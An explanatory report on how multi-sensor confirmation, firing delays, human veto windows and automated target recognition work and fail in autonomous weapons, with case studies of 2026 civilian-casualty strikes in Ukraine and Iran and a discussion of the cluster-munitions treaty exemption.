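# Multi-sensor confirmation and delayed firing in automated targeting: what they can and cannot guarantee

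## What are these safeguards, and which errors are they meant to prevent?

Multi-sensor confirmation and delayed firing are two safeguards for weapons that find their targets automatically. Under multi-sensor confirmation, a weapon fires only when two or more sensors, such as a radar and an infrared camera, identify the same object as a target. Under delayed firing, the weapon waits before it shoots so that its sensors can take new readings or a person can stop it. Both are meant to prevent a weapon from firing at an airliner, an ambulance or a friendly jet that a sensor, program or operator has mistaken for an enemy.

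In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems able to select and attack targets on their own under human supervision. These systems shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries typically aim such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. But the ICRC also sees militaries loosening those limits. As they do, avoiding attacks on the wrong target depends more on the weapon's safeguards.

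### From the first echo to the shot

In an invented example, a warship in a tense strait picks up an unknown aircraft on radar, 60 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second. If the aircraft is an attacker, the ship must fire before it comes within 15 kilometres. That leaves 45 kilometres of flight, or 180 seconds. This is the ship's *time budget*, the time between first detection and the last moment when a defensive shot can still succeed.

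What happens in those seconds is the engagement sequence. The former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the military names for it, "detect-to-engage" sequence and "kill chain". For the ship it runs like this:

1. Detection. The radar registers an echo, which could come from an aircraft, a flock of birds or heavy rain.
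2. Tracking. A computer links one echo to the next and works out speed, height and course.
3. Classification. Software compares the object with known types and finds a jet about the size of a fighter. This is the work of *automated target recognition* (ATR), software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or missile.
4. Identification. The crew or the computer tries to establish whose jet it is.
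5. The decision to fire or to hold.
6. The shot.

Classification (what an object is) is easily confused with identification (whose it is), and much of the trouble comes from the difference between them. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, points out that analysts of reconnaissance photographs can assume that a vehicle deep inside enemy territory belongs to the enemy, so they only need to know what it is. A soldier in combat may see clearly that the object ahead is a truck without knowing whose it is. When both sides own the same equipment, a correct classification from ATR is even less help in telling which side a vehicle belongs to.

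A *confirmation rule* acts at these two steps, before the decision, and sets how many sensors must agree, for example two of two or two of three. *Sensor fusion* is a looser idea in which the computer combines data from several sensors into one judgement, and a strong radar reading may outweigh an infrared camera that found nothing. A weapon can therefore carry many sensors and have no confirmation rule. Delay can act at the same steps if the machine uses the time to look again, or between the decision and the shot if a person uses it to object. After the shot, it is usually too late to intervene, but there are a few exceptions. Scharre and Horowitz cite the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators can redirect in flight.

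Safeguards along this chain can prevent the same errors, so their benefits should not be added together. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which one camp claims that better knowledge of where everyone is would prevent 75 percent of friendly-fire cases, and another claims the same for better identification devices. Both could be right, because either fix would break the same chain of mistakes. In one computer simulation of land combat, perfect knowledge of positions eliminated friendly fire, and so did perfect identification. A confirmation rule and a human veto overlap in the same way, because the second sensor will already have caught some of the errors that a person would catch.

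### What the machine is looking for

A machine that selects targets relies on a *target profile*, the set of measurable features (heat, shape, speed, emissions) that it treats as marking a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, uses landmines as the simplest case. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when more than about 10 kilograms press on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when more than about 150 kilograms do. The designer had soldiers or tanks in mind, but the mine responds only to weight, so a cow also fits the anti-vehicle profile.

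Confirmation narrows the profile by adding a condition. If the mine also had to sense the heat of an engine, the cow would not set it off. A farmer's tractor still would, because it matches the profile and both sensors have measured it correctly. Article 36 makes the same point about a weapon that homes on engine heat in an area where civilian and military vehicles mix. So the two safeguards work against misreadings. When the profile is too broad for the place, a second sensor helps only if it measures something that distinguishes civilian objects from military ones. Otherwise a commander has to keep the weapon out of that place, or a person has to recognise that the tractor is civilian.

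### Asking the aircraft

The ship in the example can check more directly whose jet it is by using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio system in which an interrogator on the ship sends a coded question and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the newer military version. Mode 5 encrypts both question and answer, and it staggers the replies at random so that those from aircraft flying close together do not interfere with each other. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last question just before weapons release that should draw an answer even from a transponder on standby.

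A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves very little, because friendly and neutral aircraft can fail to reply for many reasons. Airliners do not reply to Mode 5 because it is for military use only. Pilots sometimes switch their transponders off so that an enemy cannot detect their signals (Breaking Defense, *Just Like Top Gun*, 2020). Equipment can also fail. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) recounts a British inquiry which concluded that a Tornado jet shot down by a Patriot battery had most likely not replied because its IFF lost power. The fault can also be on the interrogating side. In a 2013 exercise, DOT&E found that the Aegis air-defence system could not take part at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.

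An aircraft's failure to reply to IFF can be weak evidence that it is hostile, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 aircraft pass the ship in a week: 60 airliners, 35 friendly military aircraft and 5 attackers. If 34 of the 35 friendly aircraft reply to the Mode 5 query, 66 aircraft remain silent, including the 5 attackers. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is therefore about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent for all the aircraft. A separate civilian transponder system helps to identify the airliners, but an airliner that fails to reply to that system also remains unknown. Breaking Defense reports a working rule that a shooter needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile". IFF can supply only the "lack of friendly", so the "positive hostile" has to come from other sensors, the aircraft's behaviour or intelligence.

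### Two errors that pull against each other

Two errors are now possible on the ship. A *wrong engagement* means firing at something that should have been spared, such as a civilian or friendly object. A *missed threat* is a real attacker that the ship engages too late or not at all. Two rates describe how prone a system is to these errors: the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless objects it declares to be threats, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of real threats it declares to be threats.

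A stricter rule usually lowers both rates, so the ship fires on fewer harmless aircraft but also stops fewer attackers. Suppose the ship's software scores every aircraft from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles an attacker. Harmless aircraft score anywhere up to 60, and real attackers score anywhere from 40 upwards. If the ship fires at everything scoring 40 or more, it stops every attacker but also hits some airliners. If it fires only above 60, it spares every airliner but lets some attackers through. No threshold in between avoids both errors. Requiring a second sensor to agree has the same effect, because an attacker then has to show up on both, and the infrared camera may detect nothing on a cloudy day.

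But a second sensor can avoid this trade-off, because it adds new information as well as a new condition. If it distinguishes airliners from attackers better than the radar does, the designer can relax the threshold on each sensor and still get fewer errors of both kinds. Tightening the rule without adding information cannot reduce both kinds of error.

The Office of Technology Assessment sketched a curve in which total losses first fall and then rise as measures against friendly fire become stricter, because friendly fire causes fewer losses but the enemy causes more. The curve has no numbers, so it can't be used to determine how strict the measures should be for any real weapon. The rise in total losses is also hard to document. After the 1991 Gulf War, critics alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon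 was not certain, but believed that a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet.

How much evidence to require before firing depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment contrasted two cases. An aircraft carrier is extremely valuable and a single attacker can cripple it, so in wartime the US Navy presumed an approaching aircraft hostile unless it was identified as friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area had further layers of defence behind them, so they could let an unknown aircraft pass and presumed it friendly until some positive evidence showed otherwise. A jet that did not identify itself would therefore be fired on near the carrier but not by the fighters, even if the sensor readings were the same.

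### Three things that go by the name of delay

The word "delay" covers three different arrangements, which protect against different mistakes.

The simplest safeguard is a *repeat look*, in which the machine keeps measuring before it decides. The radar sweeps again, or the aircraft comes close enough for the infrared camera. This doesn't require a person. It helps when the error is temporary, such as a stray echo. In the ship's case, the aircraft gets 2.5 kilometres closer during ten more seconds of looking.

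A *veto window* is the time a person has to stop a shot after a machine decides to fire or recommends firing. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, note that a supervisor needs both the time and a mechanism to override a weapon. A supervisor with twenty seconds but no working stop button cannot prevent the shot, and half a second is too short to use one. The supervisor also needs some basis for disagreeing with the computer, and an officer who sees only the symbol it has drawn on the screen has little.

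Every veto window also needs a *timeout default*, which determines whether the system fires or holds if nobody acts before the window closes. Holding risks missing a threat, while firing risks a wrong engagement. This setting largely captures the difference between having a *human in the loop* and a *human on the loop*. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, so the weapon holds if that person is absent or undecided. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene, so the weapon fires unless they do. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the two at neighbouring levels of a five-level scale. They would accept mere supervision with a veto only as an agreed exception, for example in defending ships, vehicles or bases with people in them.

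Scharre and Horowitz concede that in fast engagements, a human supervisor on the loop may be unable to veto an inappropriate shot in time and can only shut the system down afterwards to prevent further mistakes.

In a *reversible hold*, the weapon tracks, warns or circles without firing, and no countdown to a shot is running. The ship might keep its radar on the jet and call it on the radio until the jet turns away or shows hostile intent. Robotic sentry guns work similarly. According to Boulanin and colleagues, they detect and follow a target, then pass control to a command centre where a person decides whether to fire. A hold is possible only if the weapon can wait and, if a person is to end the hold, has a link to that person. The United States developed and successfully tested a small missile called LOCAAS that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack what it found.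 Work reports that the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders judged the risk of hitting something unintended too high. A data link would have let an operator give input before an attack, but it would also have added cost and new weak points. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, later called for weapons that break off an attack or seek operator input when they cannot finish in the intended time.

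### What "guarantee" can mean

People who build, buy or regulate these weapons often speak of guarantees, and the word can carry three very different strengths.

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof under stated assumptions. Engineers might prove mathematically that a ship's computer never sends a fire command unless two sensors have reported a match and 20 seconds have passed. The proof holds without exception as long as the hardware behaves as assumed, but it shows only that the computer follows this rule. If both sensors report a match for an airliner and nobody objects for 20 seconds, the computer will follow the rule and shoot the airliner down.

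A statistical bound from tests is weaker, but it concerns the outcome itself. If the system meets 300 harmless aircraft in independent trials and fires at none, its designers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent. The claim holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and a 1 percent rate would still mean firing on many airliners in a busy strait.

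In the weakest sense, a safeguard is a precaution that makes error less likely by an amount nobody has measured. Radio warnings and better training are examples, as is a veto window until someone has tested how often people use it correctly. The Office of Technology Assessment had this kind of safeguard in mind when it called reducing friendly fire feasible and eliminating it unrealistic.

The word "guarantee" is often used where only a weaker sense applies. Boulanin and colleagues write that some weapons have fail-safe mechanisms which "guarantee" that the weapon will deactivate or destroy itself in situations beyond its programming. That can be true as a conditional proof, but it rests on the large assumption that the weapon recognises such situations. In a 2018 statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, the British government promised human control of its weapons as "an absolute guarantee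 of human oversight and authority". Taken literally, this is a promise about who is in charge. It does not prevent mistaken attacks, because an officer with full authority over a weapon can still approve a shot at an airliner.

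## How does automated target recognition go wrong?

Automated target recognition can put the wrong label on an object, as when software takes a bus for a missile launcher. It can also put the right label on something that nobody should attack, such as a fuel tank at a civilian petrol station. Better sensors and more training images help prevent wrong labels, but they do little about the second problem, because a fuel tank looks the same whoever uses it.

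### From stored pictures to trained networks

ATR software first finds a patch of the sensor image that stands out from its surroundings. It then compares the patch with stored information about known types of object. The main methods differ in what information they store.

Template matching compares a new image patch with stored pictures. Engineers photograph or simulate a tank from every side, perhaps at every five degrees around the hull, which makes 72 pictures for a single viewing height. The software lays each picture over the patch and calculates how closely the bright and dark areas match. If the best score passes a minimum, the software gives the patch that picture's label; otherwise it reports no target.

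Rule-based systems such as Aegis and Patriot use fixed, written rules instead. An air-defence computer might label an object a missile if it flies above a certain speed and descends at a certain angle. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons, points out that engineers can trace afterwards why such a system produced a given output. The output can still be wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile.

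Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images, but the network stores neither the images nor written rules. After each batch, a training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that the correct labels would score higher next time. In most systems the numbers stay fixed after training, and the network uses them to score each new image for every class it was trained to recognize. It is much better than a template at recognizing a tank seen from an angle that falls between two training images. But nobody can tell from the numbers which features the network relies on. It may have learned the shape of the gun barrel or the kind of field where the tanks were photographed.

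### When the battlefield differs from the training images

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is common on battlefields. Snow changes the background. A tank that has stood overnight can be as cold as the soil around it, so an infrared camera that showed it clearly in the afternoon barely shows it at dawn. Vehicles lose wheels, carry welded-on armour cages and drive with their turrets turned backwards. A view from straight above hides a vehicle's sides, which may have supplied most of the detail in the training images.

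Radar researchers have long tested target recognition with a set of images called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force commissioned in the 1990s. In the standard test, a program learns ten types of vehicle from images in which the radar looked down at 17 degrees, and must then identify the same types at 15 degrees. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reported that their neural network got 99.1 percent right. They also tested it with a larger difference in angle. When the radar looked down at 30 degrees, the share of errors rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent, even though the network had only four types of vehicle to tell apart.

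These scores also overstate the software's ability, because the vehicles mostly stood in the open and the ground around them helped the software identify them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each part of an MSTAR image contributed to a network's classification. The background contributed because its texture happened to correlate with particular vehicle types in both the training and test images. A network that uses the background as well as the vehicle will do well on MSTAR but lose that help when the vehicle moves elsewhere. Researchers used MSTAR for decades because they had few alternatives. In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues released a dataset about ten times as large, with 40 types of vehicle in more varied scenes.

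The clearest case from real operations is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which relies on a podcast interview about the programme, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on footage of the US war in Afghanistan. When the US tried to use it to track the movement of refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was of little use. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The account gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much worse Maven performed in Ukraine.

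Americans for Responsible Innovation also claims that neither the operator nor the system can flag such errors in real time. Its own example is less extreme, because people did notice that Maven was failing in Ukraine. But they were watching refugees and had time to compare the software's output with the pictures. A crew with twenty seconds before a shot would find it much harder to notice that its software was trained on data from the wrong country.

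More training data is the obvious remedy, but a military would need a great deal of it. Photographing ten types of vehicle from 72 directions and four heights, in four seasons, on five kinds of terrain, and in three states (intact, damaged and under a net) would take 172,800 images, with only one for each combination. Makers of driverless cars can collect more data by filming more streets. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that armed forces often have many images of one kind, such as overhead views from satellites and drones, and very few of any other, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones. These can fill in missing angles, but they can't show a modification that the developers don't know about.

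Another possible answer is software that keeps learning after deployment, which might adapt to the first snow without waiting for engineers. But Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that testers certify a system as it behaves at one moment, and the certification may no longer be valid after the system changes itself. An enemy can also influence what the system learns.

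### Clutter and concealment

Even a familiar vehicle is hard for software to recognise when other things surround or cover it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, compares the sky, where an object stands out against an almost empty background, with a street in a ruined city, full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and people moving unpredictably. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. A good record in air defence is therefore weak evidence that the same software will work on a street.

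Concealment worsens the trade-off between missed threats and wrong engagements. When trees hide the rear third of a tank, its template-match score may fall below the minimum, and the software misses it. If the designer lowers the minimum to catch partly hidden tanks, the software may also mistake a large farm vehicle in plain view for a tank.

A neural network may do better here, because it can learn that a gun barrel sticking out of a hedge usually has a tank behind it. But this also makes it more likely to mistake a drainpipe sticking out of a hedge for part of a tank. A second image taken a few seconds later helps if the vehicle or the camera has moved enough to reveal more of the vehicle. If neither has moved, the new image contains almost the same information as the old one.

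### A label for everything, and a high score with it

Most classifiers assign each object a label from a fixed list. If the list consists of tank, truck and missile launcher, the classifier will label a combine harvester as one of the three unless its designers have included a way to return no label.

The percentage attached to the answer makes this problem worse. A network first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula called *softmax* then turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. An invented example shows what happens when an object resembles nothing on the list.

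| | Tank | Truck | Missile launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for a real tank | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Percentages for the real tank | 94.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Raw scores for a combine harvester | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Percentages for the harvester | 94.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

The harvester resembles every class less than the tank does, so its raw scores are all four points lower. But softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are the same for both, so the operator sees "tank, 95 percent" in both cases. The percentage measures how well "tank" fits compared with the other listed classes, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that the label is true.

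According to Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a case of such misplaced confidence in December 2021. An experimental target recogniser performed well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 percent.

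The program reported 90 percent confidence in its answers when three quarters of them were wrong. People sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25, but the 90 percent was never a measured accuracy. An officer who received 100 reports marked 90 percent would have expected about ten mistakes and got about 75. A rule that discarded every report marked below 80 percent would not have removed any of those mistakes.

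This evidence is limited because it is a general's spoken account of one experimental program, with a "maybe" in front of the key number and no published test data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the project can tell which change reduced accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Still, the case shows that a confidence score can stay high when accuracy collapses, so a commander can't use the score to tell whether accuracy has collapsed.

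One remedy is *calibration*, in which engineers compare the confidence scores with the actual share of correct answers on test images and rescale the scores to match. This works as long as the test images resemble the images the system later processes, so distribution shift can undo it. Engineers can also make the software reject any object whose highest raw score is below a set minimum. A minimum of 4 would reject the harvester in the table, but it would also reject a real tank whose camouflage had lowered its score to 3, and the defender would miss a threat.

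### What a correct label leaves out

Even a recogniser that never mislabelled anything would only compare objects with a target profile. The profile usually does not include whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or who uses a building today, though under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful depends on such facts.

Engineers could train a network to estimate a person's size or detect raised hands, and it would often be right. Taken literally, Hehir (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child or recognise an act of surrender. But each added recognition task brings its own false alarms and misses. A wounded man lying still looks much like a man lying down to aim, and a soldier may surrender by dropping a rifle behind a wall, out of any camera's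 view. A person's status can also change, or civilians can arrive, between the weapon's activation and the strike, as Outlook India notes in an article on such weapons.

Weapons that may have this problem already seem to be in use. Homeland Security News Wire reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones without a communications link used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. If the account is right, no operator could have seen a soldier raise his hands, and his safety would have depended entirely on whether the software had been designed to recognize that gesture.

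Human judgement can fail too, as Ramos's own experience shows. In 2009 radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his platoon, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting the software decide because, in his words, "AI computes; it does not judge". A person can ask a question that no designer foresaw, such as why a supposed enemy column is waving, though nobody asked one in time in Ramos's case.

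### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had sent the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then chose the exact point to hit, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks.

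The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths did not result from a recognition error. Had it flown a little higher, it might have correctly identified a propane tank and blown it up among the same people. A second sensor would have confirmed the tank. People could have spared the station only by deciding not to send the drone there.

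Nobody disputes the explosion or the three deaths, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computer was one of its Jetson Orin modules. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team inferred that the drone selected its own target. They had good grounds, since the drone apparently had no antenna for a human operator, and the unencrypted modules contained images of the terrain and code listing the classes of object to attack. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a long Romanian summary of the New York Times report, describes propane tanks only as the most probable target. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of it.

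If the investigators are right about the missing antenna, the drone also had no veto window. A longer flight would have given the software more time to scan, but no one could have called the drone back.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The error was in the data the attackers started from, US records that still listed the site as a military facility.

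The school in Minab stood on land that once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* lists other visible signs of civilian use, including separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019. But *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* in The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

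Sensors had therefore photographed the site repeatedly for years, and at least one person had understood what the images showed. Another satellite picture of the playground would not have moved the analyst's note into the right database.

Time pressure removed other chances to catch the mistake. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir planning system that grew out of Project Maven, cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that warnings to re-verify old intelligence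 went unheeded.

How much AI contributed to the Iran school strike is still unclear. In March, US Central Command, which carried out the strike, declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises their reasoning that analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's later account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, in which AI did play a part. Officials said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software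 was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. If officers skipped a check because they assumed the software would do it, they made a human mistake that they would not have made without the software. None of the reporting establishes that an AI system picked out the school and decided to attack it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did so anonymously, and the Pentagon had still not released its report by mid-October 2026.

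Bad target data can lead to deaths without any AI. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on the basis of flawed intelligence and killed three people. TRT World's coverage of Minab cites this bombing as a precedent. Maven increased the speed at which an old database entry could become a strike. The system draws on radar, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. All of these could have confirmed that a large building stood at the listed coordinates, next to a real base, even though the building was a school.

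Software might have helped if it had been designed to check how people were currently using the site. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts propose automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person investigate any mismatch. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the intelligence for reasons to rule a target out, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such checks provide information about civilian use that another radar cannot. But they find only what somebody has recorded, so they would miss a family that moved into an empty barracks last week.

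## Which weapons and warning systems already require sensors to agree?

Some anti-tank munitions, naval mines and nuclear warning systems already require two kinds of sensor to agree. Many other systems use looser forms of sensor fusion.

### Five ways to combine sensors

Suppose that the warship in the earlier example has a radar, an infrared camera and a radio receiver. Its designers could combine them in five ways:

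- All must agree. The ship fires only if every sensor reports an attacker.
- Any one suffices. A report from a single sensor is enough.
- *k of n*. A set number of sensors must agree, such as two of the three.
- A weighted score. The computer multiplies each sensor's score by a weight that reflects how much the designers trust that sensor, and the ship fires if the total passes a threshold.
- A learned model. A neural network takes in the data from all the sensors and gives one answer, using whatever combination worked best on its training examples.

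A weighted score can be mistaken for a confirmation rule. In the table below, the radar and the camera each score an aircraft from 0 to 100, and the radar's score gets 70 percent of the weight in the average.

| Rule | Radar 95, camera 5 | Radar 55, camera 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both must reach 50 | Hold | Fire |
| Either must reach 50 | Fire | Fire |
| Weighted average must reach 60 | Fire (average 68) | Hold (average 55) |

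When the radar scores 95 and the camera 5, the camera has found almost nothing, but the weighted average is high enough to fire. When both score 55, the average is too low to fire, although both scores slightly favour "attacker". A weighted score can therefore be laxer or stricter than a confirmation rule, because it measures the total strength of the evidence, whereas a confirmation rule checks that the evidence comes from more than one sensor. Designers can get both by also forbidding a shot when any sensor scores below a minimum, such as 30.

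A learned model has the same weakness, and it is harder to see because nobody chose or wrote down the weight the network gives each sensor. If the radar was usually right in the training examples, the network may have learned to ignore the camera.

*Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (Roheda, Krim and Riggan, 2019) distinguishes three stages at which a computer can combine sensors. It can merge the raw data, merge features extracted from the data, or let each sensor reach its own decision and combine the decisions. A confirmation rule needs separate decisions because it counts how many sensors agree.

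They also give the arithmetic for the two simplest rules. Suppose an infrared sensor gives a 0.8 chance that an object is hot, a laser gives a 0.7 chance that it is tank-shaped, and the chance that it is both is 0.6. If a target must be both hot and tank-shaped, the probability that the object is a target is 0.6. If either is enough, the probability is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9, with the overlap subtracted so that it isn't counted twice. The 0.6 can't be worked out from the other two numbers without knowing how heat and shape are correlated.

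Roheda and colleagues point out that a fused system's performance can also drop sharply if one sensor fails and nobody notices in time. Their remedy is a network that learns what the sensors have in common, detects when one stops fitting the pattern, and reconstructs its missing features from that common information. This suits surveillance, where the aim is to keep recognising objects. But in a weapon that requires two sensors to agree, the reconstructed reading would not be independent confirmation, because it is derived from the working sensor.

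### When one sensor points another

Many systems use *cueing*, in which one sensor finds an object and points another at it. A camera with a zoom lens covers only a small patch of sky, so a radar, which can search the whole sky, directs it to the object.

A camera cued by radar is only partly independent of the radar. It provides independent evidence about what is in its field of view, so if the radar has tracked a stray echo, the camera will show empty sky and the ship can hold fire. But the radar determines where the camera points. Suppose the radar measures a fast, diving object and then points the camera slightly wrong, at an airliner nearby. The camera correctly detects an aircraft, and the computer attaches that detection to the diving object's track. The target then counts as confirmed by both sensors, even though they measured different objects. The camera also can't catch an attacker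 that the radar missed, because it is pointed only at what the radar has found.

### Munitions that search for tanks

The clearest examples of confirmation rules are in *sensor-fuzed munitions*. These are bombs, shells or rockets that release smaller warheads (submunitions) over an area where the attacker expects armoured vehicles. Each submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile. Jenzen-Jones, director of the arms and munitions consultancy Armament Research Services, compares several designs in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021).

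BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell, has the simplest rule. Its submunitions fire only if an object's shape and heat both fit the target profile. Each submunition uses a laser scanner to measure the object's three-dimensional shape, rejecting anything too high, too low or too wide, and an infrared sensor to measure its heat.

SMArt 155, a German artillery shell with two submunitions, uses infrared, radar and a radiometer, which picks up the weak natural radio waves that all objects give off. According to *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), it checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and two of the three must match. On that description, a burned-out tank could qualify as a target on shape and material even though it is cold, and a bus with a warm engine might qualify on material and temperature despite its shape. The actual thresholds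 aren't public and may exclude both, but the examples show that it matters which two criteria match.

The American CBU-105 is a bomb that releases ten canisters, each holding four submunitions called skeets. DARPA mentions only an infrared sensor in its account of the weapon that entered the Air Force inventory in 1994. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes both a laser that detects shape and an infrared sensor that detects heat. Jenzen-Jones writes that the skeet uses "a combination" of the two, which leaves open whether both must match or whether a strong reading from one can make up for a weak one from the other.

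If a submunition finds no target, it destroys itself. A skeet self-destructs eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground, and if that fails, its battery is supposed to run out within minutes of landing. The German shell's submunitions self-destruct below a set height, and GD-OTS (2017), the General Dynamics subsidiary that offered the shell to the US Army, advertises two redundant mechanisms for this. So when the sensors don't agree, the warhead still explodes, but in the air and without a chosen target. This is much safer than leaving a live warhead on the ground, but it can still hurt people underneath.

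There is little evidence on how well these munitions select their targets. Jenzen-Jones quotes a US air controller who called in 16 CBU-105s near Kirkuk in Iraq in 2003 and said they destroyed more enemy vehicles than 16 ordinary bombs could have. The quotation comes from a publication by Textron, the maker, and covers enemy vehicles hit, not false alarms. Jenzen-Jones also notes that recent models are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so. In 2021 he wrote that BONUS and SMArt 155 had not been used in combat. Ukraine has since fired both, but most of the public evidence is videos of successful hits, which can't show how often the shells select the wrong target.

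### The exception in the cluster-munitions treaty

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, because they hit wide areas and leave duds that kill people later. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
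4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out.

SMArt 155 passes with two submunitions of six to seven kilograms. The CBU-105 fails because it contains 40 skeets of about 3.4 kilograms each.

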